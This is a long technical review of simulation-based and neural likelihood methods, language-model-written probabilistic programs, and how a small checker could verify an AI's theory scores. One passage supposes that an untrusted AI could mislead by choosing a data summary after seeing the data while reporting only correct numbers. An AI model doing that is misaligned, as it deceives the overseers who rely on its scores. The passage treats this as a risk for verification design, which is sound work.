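Guaranteed bounds on a score become impractical once a theory has more than a few latent variables, and the most detailed scientific theories have enormous numbers of them. A simulation of particles passing through a detector can have billions, according to *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019). Such theories usually exist only as *simulators*, programs that generate artificial data but give no usable formula for the probability of any particular data.

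A simulator is already a probabilistic program, but its output is data. To score it against observed data, someone has to add up the probabilities of all the runs that could have produced those data.

### A board with a million paths

On a Galton board, a ball falls through rows of nails, bounces left or right at each row, and lands in a bin at the bottom. A board with 20 rows has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths but only 21 bins, because the number of bounces to the right determines the bin. The middle bin requires ten bounces to the right, and 184,756 paths lead there. If left and right are equally likely at every row, all paths have the same probability, and the ball lands in the middle bin with probability 184,756 / 1,048,576, or about 0.176.

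*Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues, 2018) uses a harder version in which the chance of bouncing left depends on the nail. Suppose nails left of the centre line send the ball right with probability 3/4, nails right of it send the ball left with probability 3/4, and nails on the line are fair. The paths then have different probabilities, so counting them is not enough. On a board with three rows, three paths have exactly one bounce to the right. Such a path has probability 3/16 if that bounce comes first or second, and 3/32 if it comes last. The bin where these three paths end therefore has probability 15/32.

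Brehmer and colleagues write that such a sum becomes intractable as the board grows. For this board, though, there is a shortcut. What happens to a ball next depends only on the nail it has reached, not on how it got there, so we can add up the probabilities of all the paths to a nail and carry only the total forward. If P(*n*, *k*) is the probability that the ball has bounced right *k* times after *n* rows, then

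P(*n* + 1, *k*) = P(*n*, *k*) × L(*n*, *k*) + P(*n*, *k* − 1) × R(*n*, *k* − 1)

where L and R are the chances that the nail at that position sends the ball left or right. Twenty rows have 210 nails, so the whole calculation takes 420 multiplications. The middle bin gets a probability of 0.667. A ball that lands there is therefore 3.8 times as probable under the theory of uneven nails as under the theory of fair ones, and a checker could confirm this in an instant by redoing the calculation.

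Now suppose that each bounce also makes the ball spin, that the spin affects later bounces, and that half of it survives from one nail to the next. Two balls that reach the same nail by different routes always have different spins, so their probabilities can't be merged. The calculation has to follow every path separately. A computer can still follow a million paths, but a board with 100 rows has about 10³⁰. Without spin, the same board needs only 5,050 nails' worth of arithmetic. (Rounding the spin to a few values would bring the shortcut back, but it would score a slightly different theory.)

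### Why real theories are like the spinning ball

In particle physics, a theory with a few unknowns, such as particle masses, describes a collision. The particles that come out scatter off the detector's material and produce more particles, and the detector records millions of sensor readings. Many different histories could have produced the same readings.

Other fields have the same problem. Population geneticists have DNA from living individuals, but no record of the family tree that connects them or of when each mutation happened. Epidemiologists have reported cases but rarely know who infected whom. Cosmologists can map the galaxies, but the map depends on random ripples in the early universe that nobody can observe directly. In each case, the likelihood is a sum or an integral over every possible unobserved history. Merging histories that reach the same state doesn't help much, because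 the state, such as the health of everyone in a city, has too many possible values to list.

All this is for a single setting of the theory's parameters. The marginal likelihood also requires averaging over them.

Where a usable likelihood formula exists, it typically takes less computation than simulation to reach the same accuracy, as *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) notes. Requiring a written likelihood is therefore most limiting in fields where nobody has such a formula.

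### What the workarounds leave for a checker

*Approximate Bayesian computation* replaces the sum with trial and error. It draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the run if the output is close enough to the real data. For Theory B, where a coin has an unknown chance *p* of landing heads, it would draw *p*, simulate three tosses, and keep the run if all three land heads. The fraction of runs it keeps approaches 1/4, which is the marginal likelihood.

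With a thousand tosses, practically no simulated run would match the data exactly, so researchers accept near matches and compare summaries of the data, such as the number of heads. Using a summary can change which theory the data favour. For example, a summary might record only whether at least one of three tosses landed heads. Theory A, the fair coin, gives at least one head a probability of 7/8, and Theory B gives it 3/4. Three heads would then count slightly in favour of Theory A, although the full data favour Theory B by two to one.

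A checker could rerun the simulator with its own random numbers and confirm roughly how many runs match, but this would confirm only the score of a summary of the data. It would also take many runs. *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models* (Gutmann and Corander, 2015) reduced the number of runs by several orders of magnitude by modelling the mismatch between simulated and real data, but the user must then trust that model too.

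Another common method is to reduce the data to a few numbers and assume that these follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a centre and spread taken from theory or simulations. This gives an explicit, normalised likelihood that a very small program can evaluate, but the checker can't confirm that the numbers follow a bell curve. On the 20-row board with fair nails, the bell curve with the correct centre and spread gives the middle bin a probability of 0.178, very close to the true 0.176, but its probability for each outermost bin is more than eight times too high. The approximation is worst for surprising data, which often do the most to separate two theories.

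Christophe Andrieu and Gareth Roberts found a way to avoid approximating the likelihood. Statisticians often explore a posterior with a sampler that proposes moves between parameter values and compares likelihoods to accept or reject each one. In 2009 they proved that the sampler still converges to the exact posterior if random estimates replace the likelihoods. The estimates must be unbiased and never negative, and the sampler must reuse its estimate for the current value until it moves.

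For the spinning ball, such an estimate is easy to get by simulating many balls through the first 19 rows, calculating each one's chance of reaching the observed bin on the last bounce, and averaging those chances. Someone could prove once, in a proof assistant, that this estimate is unbiased. But the sampler is exact only in the long run, and no certificate shows that a particular run was long enough. The sampler also gives only the posterior for the parameters within one theory and doesn't score the theory itself.

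### Learning the ratio from examples

The newest workaround, *neural simulation-based inference*, trains a neural network on simulated data to estimate the likelihood or, more often, the ratio of two likelihoods. One way, which doesn't require anyone to write down a likelihood, is to train the network to predict which theory produced each example. If Theory A and Theory B each simulate the same number of sequences, Theory B will produce two thirds of the sequences with three heads. The best possible prediction for a sequence with three heads therefore gives Theory B a probability of 2/3. Dividing that by Theory A's 1/3 gives 2, which is the ratio of the two scores, 1/4 and 1/8.

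Brehmer and colleagues make the training more efficient by using information from inside the simulator. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths may be impractical, but the probability of any one path is a product of known numbers. On the three-row board, the three paths with one bounce to the right are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75 times as probable with the uneven nails as with the fair ones. If the nails are fair, the three paths are equally common, so the average ratio is 1.25, which is also the ratio of the bin's two probabilities, 15/32 and 3/8. A network that is given only the bin and trained to predict the path's ratio with the smallest squared error will learn that average, if it has enough examples.

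A checker could confirm each path's ratio exactly, and it could run the finished network on the real data to confirm its output. Neither check shows that the network learned the right average.

Some methods add a guarantee about the final answer. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (Al Kadhim, Prosper and Prosper, 2023) constructs confidence sets that provably contain the true parameters at least as often as stated. Its examples include an epidemic model with an intractable likelihood. The guarantee applies to parameter estimation and depends on an accurate simulator. It does not provide a score for comparing that simulator with a rival.

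### How much the Higgs measurement gained

ATLAS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, has analysed the same data with and without neural likelihood ratios. It was looking for "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which appear briefly with far more than the particle's usual mass. The data came from collisions that produced two Z bosons, which then decayed into four electrons or muons.

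The earlier analysis sorted the collisions into a histogram. The number of collisions in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, so the likelihood was explicit. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) replaced the histogram in the most informative part of the data with networks that estimate a likelihood ratio for each collision from 14 measured quantities. Both analyses selected the same collisions.

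The signal strength in the table is 1 if the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, is right and 0 if off-shell Higgs bosons do not occur. "Expected" results are what each method should find on typical data if the Standard Model is right. The last two rows add a second kind of decay, which ATLAS did not reanalyse with networks.

| | Histogram | Neural ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against zero, expected | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
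| Evidence against zero, observed | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| 68% range for signal strength, expected | 0 to 2.14 | 0.05 to 2.04 |
| 68% range, observed | 0.02 to 2.00 | 0.33 to 1.62 |
| 68% range with second decay, expected | 0.08 to 1.90 | 0.17 to 1.83 |
| 68% range with second decay, observed | 0.54 to 1.81 | 0.61 to 1.67 |

If there were no off-shell Higgs bosons, a result of 0.8σ or more would turn up about 21% of the time, and one of 2.5σ or more about 0.6% of the time. That is a large improvement, and it came from data ATLAS already had.

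Some of it was luck, because if the Standard Model is right, evidence as strong as ATLAS observed has only an 11% chance of occurring. The expected results are a fairer comparison of the methods, and they show that the size of the improvement depends greatly on what is measured. The expected evidence against zero more than doubled, but the expected 68% range became only 7% narrower. With the second decay included, the range became 9% narrower, about the same as collecting 20% more data.

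The rival experiment CMS reached a similar result with an explicit likelihood. ATLAS notes that CMS had already improved its measurements by using better-chosen observables, histograms in more dimensions and narrower bins. In *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass and width*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) excluded the absence of off-shell Higgs bosons at 3.8σ, compared with 3.7σ for the combined ATLAS result. This is not a clean test of the methods because the two experiments have different detectors and data. Still, it suggests that a well-built explicit likelihood can be competitive.

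### Could the network choose the histogram instead?

A companion paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), examined where the gain comes from, using simulated data and a simplified version of the measurement. An ordinary histogram uses the same observable for every signal strength, which loses information here because no single observable is best for all of them. The signal interferes with other processes, and the pattern of collisions changes shape as the signal gets stronger.

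The ATLAS researchers therefore used the networks to calculate a separate observable for each signal strength, and made histograms of these observables. With the same 15 bins, this did better than the ordinary histogram. With 20, 30 and then 90 bins, the results came increasingly close to those of the full neural method. So most of the loss came from a poor choice of observable and wide bins rather than from having an explicit likelihood. However, narrow bins need more simulated collisions to fill them and can make the calculation unstable.

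If a network only chooses the observable, poor training makes the analysis less sensitive but does not bias the result, because the Poisson formula still gives the probability of the count in each bin. Poor training can bias the result if the network also supplies the likelihood ratios. An untrusted AI could therefore search for a good observable, and a small checker could calculate the likelihood from the histogram.

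The program would still have to rely on the simulator for the expected number of collisions in each bin. Someone would also have to choose the observable before looking at the data. Otherwise an AI could favor Theory A by choosing "at least one head" as the observable after seeing three heads, even though every number it reported would be correct.

### What the neural method costs

Training the networks for the simplified ATLAS measurement, with 500 in an ensemble, took about 4,000 GPU hours. The full measurement used between 100 and 700 networks for each physical process. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) cites ATLAS figures of 10 to 20 CPU hours and 100 to 500 gigabytes of memory to find the maximum of one likelihood with millions of events, once the networks are trained. It also points out that random scatter in a limited set of simulated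 events shifts the maximum from its correct position.

Even normalisation depends on simulation. *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (2026) estimates one term of the likelihood ratio, an integral over every collision that could have occurred, by summing over simulated events. This sum is the slowest part of the calculation, because there are usually many more simulated events than real ones. A checker that recalculated the score would have to repeat the sum, and its result would still depend on neural networks it had not verified.

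Newer studies confirm that neural methods can extract more information from LHC data than histograms can. *Unbinning global LHC analyses* (Bahl, Plehn and Schmal, 2025) found that this still held in a combined analysis of four processes that each produce a pair of heavy particles.

How accurately a network estimates the likelihood can depend on how it is trained. When the unknown is a particle's mass, changing it moves the signal to a different part of the data, so the network needs simulations for many possible masses. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (Bahl and Das, 2026) includes a simple case where the exact likelihood can be calculated. With the same number of simulated events, training the network in one round gave significantly less accurate and less well-calibrated likelihoods than training it in several rounds that concentrated on the masses the data favoured. In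 most real problems, no exact likelihood is available for this comparison.

*Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios* (2026) presents methods that give up a modest amount of sensitivity to keep some or all of the reliability guarantees of traditional parametric methods, which assume a formula with a few adjustable numbers.

### Larger gains from maps of galaxies

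Some gains in cosmology have been larger. Cosmologists usually reduce a map of galaxies to a *power spectrum*, which measures how strongly the galaxies cluster at each scale. They compare this with a prediction from approximate equations and typically assume Gaussian errors. The equations fail at small scales, where gravity has pulled matter into dense clumps, so standard analyses leave those scales out.

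The SimBIG project uses simulations instead. Its first analysis, *SIMBIG* (2022), still reduced the map to a power spectrum but included scales two and a half times smaller than standard analyses do. It measured σ₈, which describes how clumpy the universe is, 27% more precisely than they do.

*SimBIG* (2023), a later analysis, worked from the galaxy map itself. Its estimate of the share of matter in the universe agreed with standard power-spectrum analyses, but its constraint on σ₈ was 2.65 times tighter. With the same method and summary, that improvement would ordinarily take about seven times as much data. Most of the gain therefore appeared only after the researchers stopped compressing the map into a power spectrum. That compression makes an explicit likelihood practical.

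These comparisons don't isolate the loss from using an explicit likelihood as cleanly as the ATLAS one does, because SimBIG also had better predictions at small scales, which would improve a standard analysis too. But SimBIG's results depend more on how the simulations place galaxies within the surrounding matter. The 2023 analysis passed a test on simulations built in a different way. That is good evidence that its result does not depend on one particular simulator, but it can't exclude an error that all the simulators share.

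### Turning an existing simulator into a probabilistic program

Physicists have spent years writing their simulators and are unlikely to rewrite them in a small, safe language. *Etalumis* (2019) describes a compromise, which is to connect an existing simulator to a probabilistic programming system. Its main example is Sherpa, a large simulator of particle collisions that ATLAS also used in its Higgs measurement.

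Whenever the simulator needs a random number, it sends the controlling program a request that names the distribution. The controlling program chooses the value, records its probability, and sends the value back. On the Galton board, it would choose each bounce and record the chance of that bounce at that nail. At the end of a run, the system has a full record of the path and its exact probability. The physics code can stay in its original language, and only its requests for random numbers have to change.

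This makes every path explicit, but not the sum over paths. Etalumis estimates posteriors with a random-walk sampler or with importance sampling, in which a neural network uses the observed data to propose values likely to have produced them. Training that network took 1,024 nodes of the Cori supercomputer, each with 32 processor cores. The demonstration covered the decay of one particle, the tau lepton, and was not a full measurement like the one by ATLAS.

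For a checker, this is better than a network that supplies the likelihood, because bad suggestions can't invalidate importance sampling's probable lower bound. The checker would only have to draw its own random numbers and verify the probability of each path. The simulator would need a final step that gives the measurement an explicit probability, for example with a formula for the noise in each sensor.

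The trusted base would still include the whole simulator, because the code between the random draws determines what each path leads to. A person could read a small kernel in an afternoon, but not this code. The lower bound also wouldn't be enough to show that one simulator scores higher than another, because that requires an upper bound on the loser's score, which random samples don't give.

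## How well do explicit programs written by language models predict?

An AI that proposes new theories could avoid the trouble with simulators by giving each theory an explicit likelihood from the start. But the resulting program might predict worse than the AI would by answering directly, and some subjects may not be possible to express as a program.

Researchers have tested programs written by language models on tables of numbers, simulated experiments, games and everyday reasoning. The programs often predict better than the same language model answering directly, mostly when data are scarce or the situation is new. So far, they have done better only where someone had already represented the problem in numbers or symbols.

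### Propose, fit, score, revise, average

The idea is older than today's language models. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) described a system that models data with a collection of probabilistic programs, sampling each program's structure and parameters together. Systems like this search a restricted language that people design for one kind of data. For example, a language for time series might offer trends, cycles and noise, and the search can only combine these.

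Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, removed the restriction by having a language model write the programs. The model proposes some, criticises how well they fit, and proposes better ones. Li and colleagues report that the results were on a par with models designed by human experts. (Symbolic regression, a related field, searches for a formula instead of a whole program. Boussif and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, work on the version that looks for a probability distribution over formulas.)

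Later systems mostly use some or all of these steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the problem and writes candidate programs.
2. Ordinary statistical software fits each program's unknown numbers to the data.
3. Each program gets a score, either its marginal likelihood or its accuracy on data held back from the fitting.
4. The language model sees where the programs went wrong and writes new ones.
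5. The final prediction is an average over the surviving programs, weighted by their scores.

RefineStat, by Kanda and colleagues, focuses on the fourth step. When a fitted program fails a statistical reliability check, the language model rewrites the program's prior or likelihood.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) uses many programs instead of revising them. In one test problem, the task is to predict whether it will rain tomorrow from a record of 22 days, eight of them rainy. The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and gave a chance of rain near 8/22, or 36%. Others allowed for weather that persists. In the data, the weather stayed the same from one day to the next 17 times out of 21 (the paper says 14), and it had rained on the last three days. A plain average of all the programs gave a 57% chance of rain. Weighting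 them by marginal likelihood raised this to 79%, almost entirely because of one program that tracked patterns over several days.

We can't tell from one future day which forecast was better, and Domke's other results are mixed. For opinion polls and city temperatures, the weighted average had no obvious advantage over the plain one. The weighted average was clearly better for inferring how much gold lies along a rod from 150 yes-or-no tests, but only 71 of the 16,384 programs written for that problem ran. Domke did not compare any of these forecasts with the language model's direct answers to the same questions.

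The averaging in the last step also tends to put nearly all the weight on one program. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write 250 programs to predict the yearly damage that wildfires, floods and hurricanes do in American counties. With data from only 20 counties, one program got at least 99.8% of the weight in each task. This can happen under *misspecification*, when none of the programs describes the process that produced the data.

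Bhide and colleagues tried choosing the weights by how well the mixture predicts each county from the others. For hurricanes, this moved the weight to entirely different programs, but the log score on ten new counties, where higher is better, barely changed, from −5.98 to −6.00. The marginal likelihood had therefore put almost all the weight on one set of programs when another predicted about equally well. For floods, both methods scored −370. Even if that is the total for all ten counties, it averages −37 per county, a density of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the winning programs gave the actual damage almost no probability.

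### Tables and small experiments

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing programs helps a language model do science. The model runs up to ten experiments on each of ten simulated problems, including how a disease spreads and how dugongs grow, and then predicts new results. GPT-4o on its own did about as well as a version that could also write and fit a program in PyMC. The programs tended to be too simple, using straight lines for relationships that curve.

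The language model used the fitted program to plan experiments and explain its findings, so this was not quite a comparison between a program and a language model.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) got much better predictions from programs written by a language model than from the same model predicting directly. The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only proposes new programs when the existing ones fit badly. Numerical software fits the programs to the data, weights them, and picks the next experiment where their predictions differ most. When predicting directly, the language model had all the data in its prompt. In one version, this was exactly the data that Murphy's system had collected, so any difference in results came from the prediction and not from the choice of experiments.

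The programs predicted new experiments more accurately in all three of the main tests:

| Task | Experiments allowed | What the programs describe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of chemical reactions | 25 | A formula with up to seven inputs |
| Blood sugar in virtual diabetes patients | 6 | Hidden quantities that change over time |
| Electrical activity of simulated neurons | 10 | Hidden quantities that change partly at random |

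Murphy notes that the comparison does not equalise computing power, since the program system spends most of its time on numerical fitting. The system also had an advantage in chemistry, because Murphy seeded its search with nine standard reaction laws and the benchmark consists of nine standard mechanisms and 48 compound ones.

Some of the failures in the chemistry results are visible in the formulas. For one reaction, the speed depends on a power of the concentration. After 15 experiments, Murphy's system chose a law in which the speed levels off, and its error was more than twice the benchmark's passing limit. A rival system that fits power laws passed easily. For a more complicated reaction, the rival's formula raised temperature to the power of 25.8 and multiplied the result by about 10⁻⁶⁹. That can imitate the true, exponential effect of temperature over a narrow range. A chemist would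 know from the formula not to trust it outside that range, but could not tell this from a direct prediction.

The scores are less suitable for a checker than the formulas. For chemistry and blood sugar, Murphy approximated the marginal likelihood with BIC, which takes the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters and applies a penalty for each parameter. For three heads in a row, the best value of *p* in Theory B gives a likelihood of 1, which the penalty divides by √3. This gives 0.58, more than twice the true marginal likelihood of 0.25. Theory A has no parameters, so its score of 0.125 is still correct, and the ratio of Theory B's score to Theory A's rises from 2 to 4.6. A checker could easily recalculate BIC, but with so few data it is a poor approximation of the marginal likelihood that Bayes' rule requires.

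For the neurons, the most accurate programs were also the hardest to score. In one case, a program with random ion channels had an error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for a version without randomness. But as with the spinning ball on the Galton board, the system can only estimate the more accurate program's likelihood from random samples.

A small neural network can also write the programs. *From Data to Program* (Klüttermann, Ding and Akoglu, 2026) trains one to read a table of data and write a program that generates similar data. The program belongs to one of three standard families, and ordinary optimisation then adjusts its numbers. The paper compares this method with TabPFN, a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others without writing an explicit model.

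On 96 synthetic tables, the programs and TabPFN estimated the logarithm of the data's density about equally well, with average errors of 2.26 and 2.27. The programs ranked the data points by probability more accurately and took 13 seconds per table, compared with 203 for TabPFN. TabPFN's densities do not integrate to one, so Klüttermann and colleagues could not compare the two by likelihood, and a normalisation check would reject TabPFN's scores.

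Those tables came from the same three families that the network had learned to write. This favours the programs, because adjusting a program's numbers can't give it a structure that its family lacks. When the tables contained unfamiliar variants, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.90 to 0.71. On real tables, the mismatch between generated and actual data was about 67 times as large as on the synthetic ones, though still smaller than TabPFN's.

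### Games and puzzles

In games, a program can predict what happens next, and a planner can use the predictions to choose moves. Earlier systems that wrote one large program to make these predictions worked only in text games and simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity. For example, one predicts that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2.

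The small programs are ordinary Python with no probabilities in them, because language models write such code more reliably. The system turns each prediction into a distribution by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on every other value. It then raises each distribution to the power of a learned weight, multiplies the distributions, and rescales the result to sum to one.

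Suppose there are five possible speeds, from −2 to 2. A program with weight 1 gives −2 a probability of 0.96 and each other speed 0.01. Another, with weight 0.5, does the same for a speed of 0. The products are

−2: 0.96 × 0.01^0.5 = 0.096

0: 0.01 × 0.96^0.5 = 0.0098

and 0.001 for each of the other three speeds. They add up to 0.109, and dividing by this gives −2 a probability of 0.88 and 0 a probability of 0.09.

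A small checker could redo this sum, since each property of each object has a limited number of values. For the harder game, though, Piriyakulkij and colleagues added rules that exclude impossible scenes. These rules make the properties depend on one another, so a checker could no longer normalise each one separately.

They tested the system on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is 100 points for collecting a key. Both also had an altered version, with extra balls and opponents or a rearranged level:

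| Player | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| One large program (WorldCoder) | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many small programs (PoE-World) | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Neural network, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

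The small programs needed a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of play. They also worked in the altered games without a new demonstration. The neural network needed more than a million steps to overtake them at Pong, but eventually played far better. It never collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge. In a separate count, the planner using the programs collected the key in five of nine attempts.

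Game scores depend on the planner as well as the predictions. On random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the small programs predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, and the single large program 10%. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not run the same test on a neural network that predicts the next frame. They mention one whose predictions still showed players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of data, but they did not measure it on their two games.

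*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) covers a simpler case, puzzles about hidden rules. In each of its 250 problems, someone sees a list of numbers before and after an unknown operation, such as reversing the list, and has to work out the operation. A language model describes each hypothesis in English and in Python. The prior favours short descriptions. The likelihood is an explicit rule with a noise term θ, initially set to 1/100. An example counts for 1 − θ if the program gives the right answer and for θ if it doesn't.

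A program that fits all ten examples scores 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, about a hundred times more than one that fits nine, which scores 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or 0.009. Without the noise term, the program that fits nine would score zero, so a single mislabelled example would permanently eliminate the correct rule.

This likelihood would fail a normalisation check. It assigns the whole of θ to every possible wrong list instead of dividing it among them, so the total over all lists is far more than one. This doesn't favour any hypothesis, because all of them have the same fault. But dividing θ would penalise each mismatch much more heavily, so the posteriors would change.

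The system used only five proposals at a time, but it matched people's accuracy across the 250 problems more closely than an earlier program search that tried up to 500,000. According to the paper, language models on their own don't solve these problems or behave like people on them. The main language model was GPT-4, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

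### Everyday reasoning

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, asked people and AI systems questions about short sports stories. A story might give the winners of several canoe races, followed by questions about how strong one rower is and who will win the next race. Llama-3.1-70B translated each story into code, added relevant background knowledge, listed what depends on what, and wrote a probabilistic program. Standard software then ran the program many times and kept the runs that matched the story.

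The researchers compared the programs' answers with those the same language model gave directly, with and without written reasoning. Overall, the programs' answers were closer to people's. The gap was widest when other participants had added surprising details, such as a rower's energy drink or an injured shoulder. When answering directly, the model often gave surprises too much weight. If a fast runner lost once to a slow one, it might judge the fast runner slow and the slow one fast, despite all the other races. For the biathlon, the two approaches matched people about equally well.

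These stories have no correct answers to compare with, so matching people doesn't show that a system is right. The hidden-rule research shows that matching people and being right can diverge. In Zendo, a game of guessing a rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes, giving the system more computing power eventually made it less like people, who don't consider every possibility.

The programs also contain numbers that the language model supplied and nobody measured. In one, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3, and in another a pulled muscle multiplies it by 0.7. The Scientist AI's network would likewise supply the laboratory's false alarm rate in the toxicity example. The advantage of the program is that people can see these numbers in the code and question them.

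### Perception and free text

None of these systems starts from raw pictures or sound. PoE-World uses separate software to turn each frame of a game into a list of objects. The software was so unreliable that the researchers had to repair it by hand for each game, so they tried only two. The program's likelihood doesn't account for the software's mistakes, so a checker could confirm every probability even if the list described a scene that never occurred.

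A program can assign probabilities to images if people design the right language first. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues used programs made of pen strokes to recognise new handwritten characters from a single example about as well as people do, though the language they used describes only pen strokes.

With free text, the likelihood itself is often the difficult part. In the shopping task in *Induction and Inquiry*, an assistant asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. To update its beliefs, it needs the probability that someone who wants a particular shampoo would give a particular answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that a Python program generally can't express how well a product fits an answer, so they ask a language model for the probability. The assistant asked more informative questions than one that relied on prompts alone. Its Bayesian arithmetic was exact,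 but the probabilities it used were a neural network's estimates.

### Comparisons nobody seems to have run

Nobody seems to have compared a program written by a language model with a strong neural predictor on ordinary prose or raw images, scoring both by the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. Even in simpler domains, most studies measure something else. Murphy mainly scores average predictions, PoE-World reports game scores, and Wong and colleagues measure agreement with people. A system can do well on all of these measures and still be badly overconfident, which matters when its probabilities are used to compare theories.

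Also, no comparison gives a leading current model the same computing budget for answering directly as for writing and fitting programs. Apart from Murphy's, the comparisons with direct answers used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. A newer model might predict better on its own, but it would probably write better programs too.

Most importantly for a checker, none of these systems had to write its programs in a language that guarantees normalisation. The SafeStan test counted how many published models fit its rules, but not how much accuracy the others would lose if they were rewritten to fit.

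## What can be checked if the likelihood still comes from a neural network?

A hypothesis such as "this patient needs urgent care" is easy to state in English but hard to turn into a program that assigns probabilities to data. A language model can score it instead. Used this way, the language model is a *neural scorer*, a neural network that supplies likelihoods or probabilities without an explicit model. People can't read a neural scorer as they would a four-line program, but they can test whether its outputs are consistent with each other, confirm which network produced them, and sometimes prove how often a very small network is right.

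### Hypotheses in plain English

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps ten hypotheses at a time, each written in English. In one test, the system is given lists of four whole numbers, each list labelled 0 or 1, and has to find the rule behind the labels. One of its hypotheses was the correct rule, that the label is 1 when the sum of the numbers is even.

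To score a hypothesis, the system gives its text and one of the lists to a language model, Llama-3-70B, and asks for the label. The factor for that list is 0.95 if the answer matches the data and 0.05 if it doesn't. The hypothesis's score is the product of the factors for all the lists, as in the hidden-rule puzzles of Piriyakulkij and colleagues. The system weights the hypotheses by their scores, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and has the language model revise them.

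In three runs of this test, the weighted vote labelled every new list correctly. A plain majority vote over five separate searches was right only 67% of the time, because the searches that found wrong rules outvoted those that found the right one. But all seven tasks were small and artificial.

A checker could easily redo the scoring. The likelihood is normalised, since the probabilities of the two possible labels, 0.95 and 0.05, add up to one. But the checker could not confirm that the language model had applied the hypothesis correctly. If the model adds four numbers wrongly, the likelihood of the correct rule falls by a factor of 19. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's weak arithmetic makes their method less suitable for precise numerical predictions. Bengio and colleagues expected their network to have the same trouble with quantum physics.

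The prior is even harder to check, because it is whatever the language model tends to write, and the system never calculates it. It affects which hypotheses the system considers, but not their weights.

Another approach uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers. These depend on how the question is worded. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a model that might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that leaves the evidence unchanged, it might give them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so their probabilities can be added, and the total is 0.60 for both wordings.

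Even 0.60 is only a probability about words. Dixon converts such totals into probabilities about the patient by calibrating them on cases where the correct posterior is known. In simulations, the results were close to the correct posteriors for new cases and changed little under paraphrase, although they still depended on the order of the evidence. For most scientific theories, nobody has a set of correct posteriors to calibrate with.

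### Do the numbers agree with each other?

People can notice when a scorer contradicts itself, even if they don't know the right answer. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether language models obey the law of total probability, which relates the probability of an event to its probabilities in each possible case.

One question concerns a textile plant that may close. Several sources have reported on it, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. From the newspaper's track record and the other reports, the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

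0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so a model could not see one answer while giving another. Potash measured incoherence as the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Seven models answered 90 questions of this type. Potash also asked some of them in three different wordings to find out how much of the gap persists when the wording changes:

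| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it covers fewer questions and gives large gaps more weight, and its margins of error are wide. Still, Gemini and GLM seem to differ. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several of them would help, whereas Gemini's contradictions tended to remain however Potash phrased the question.

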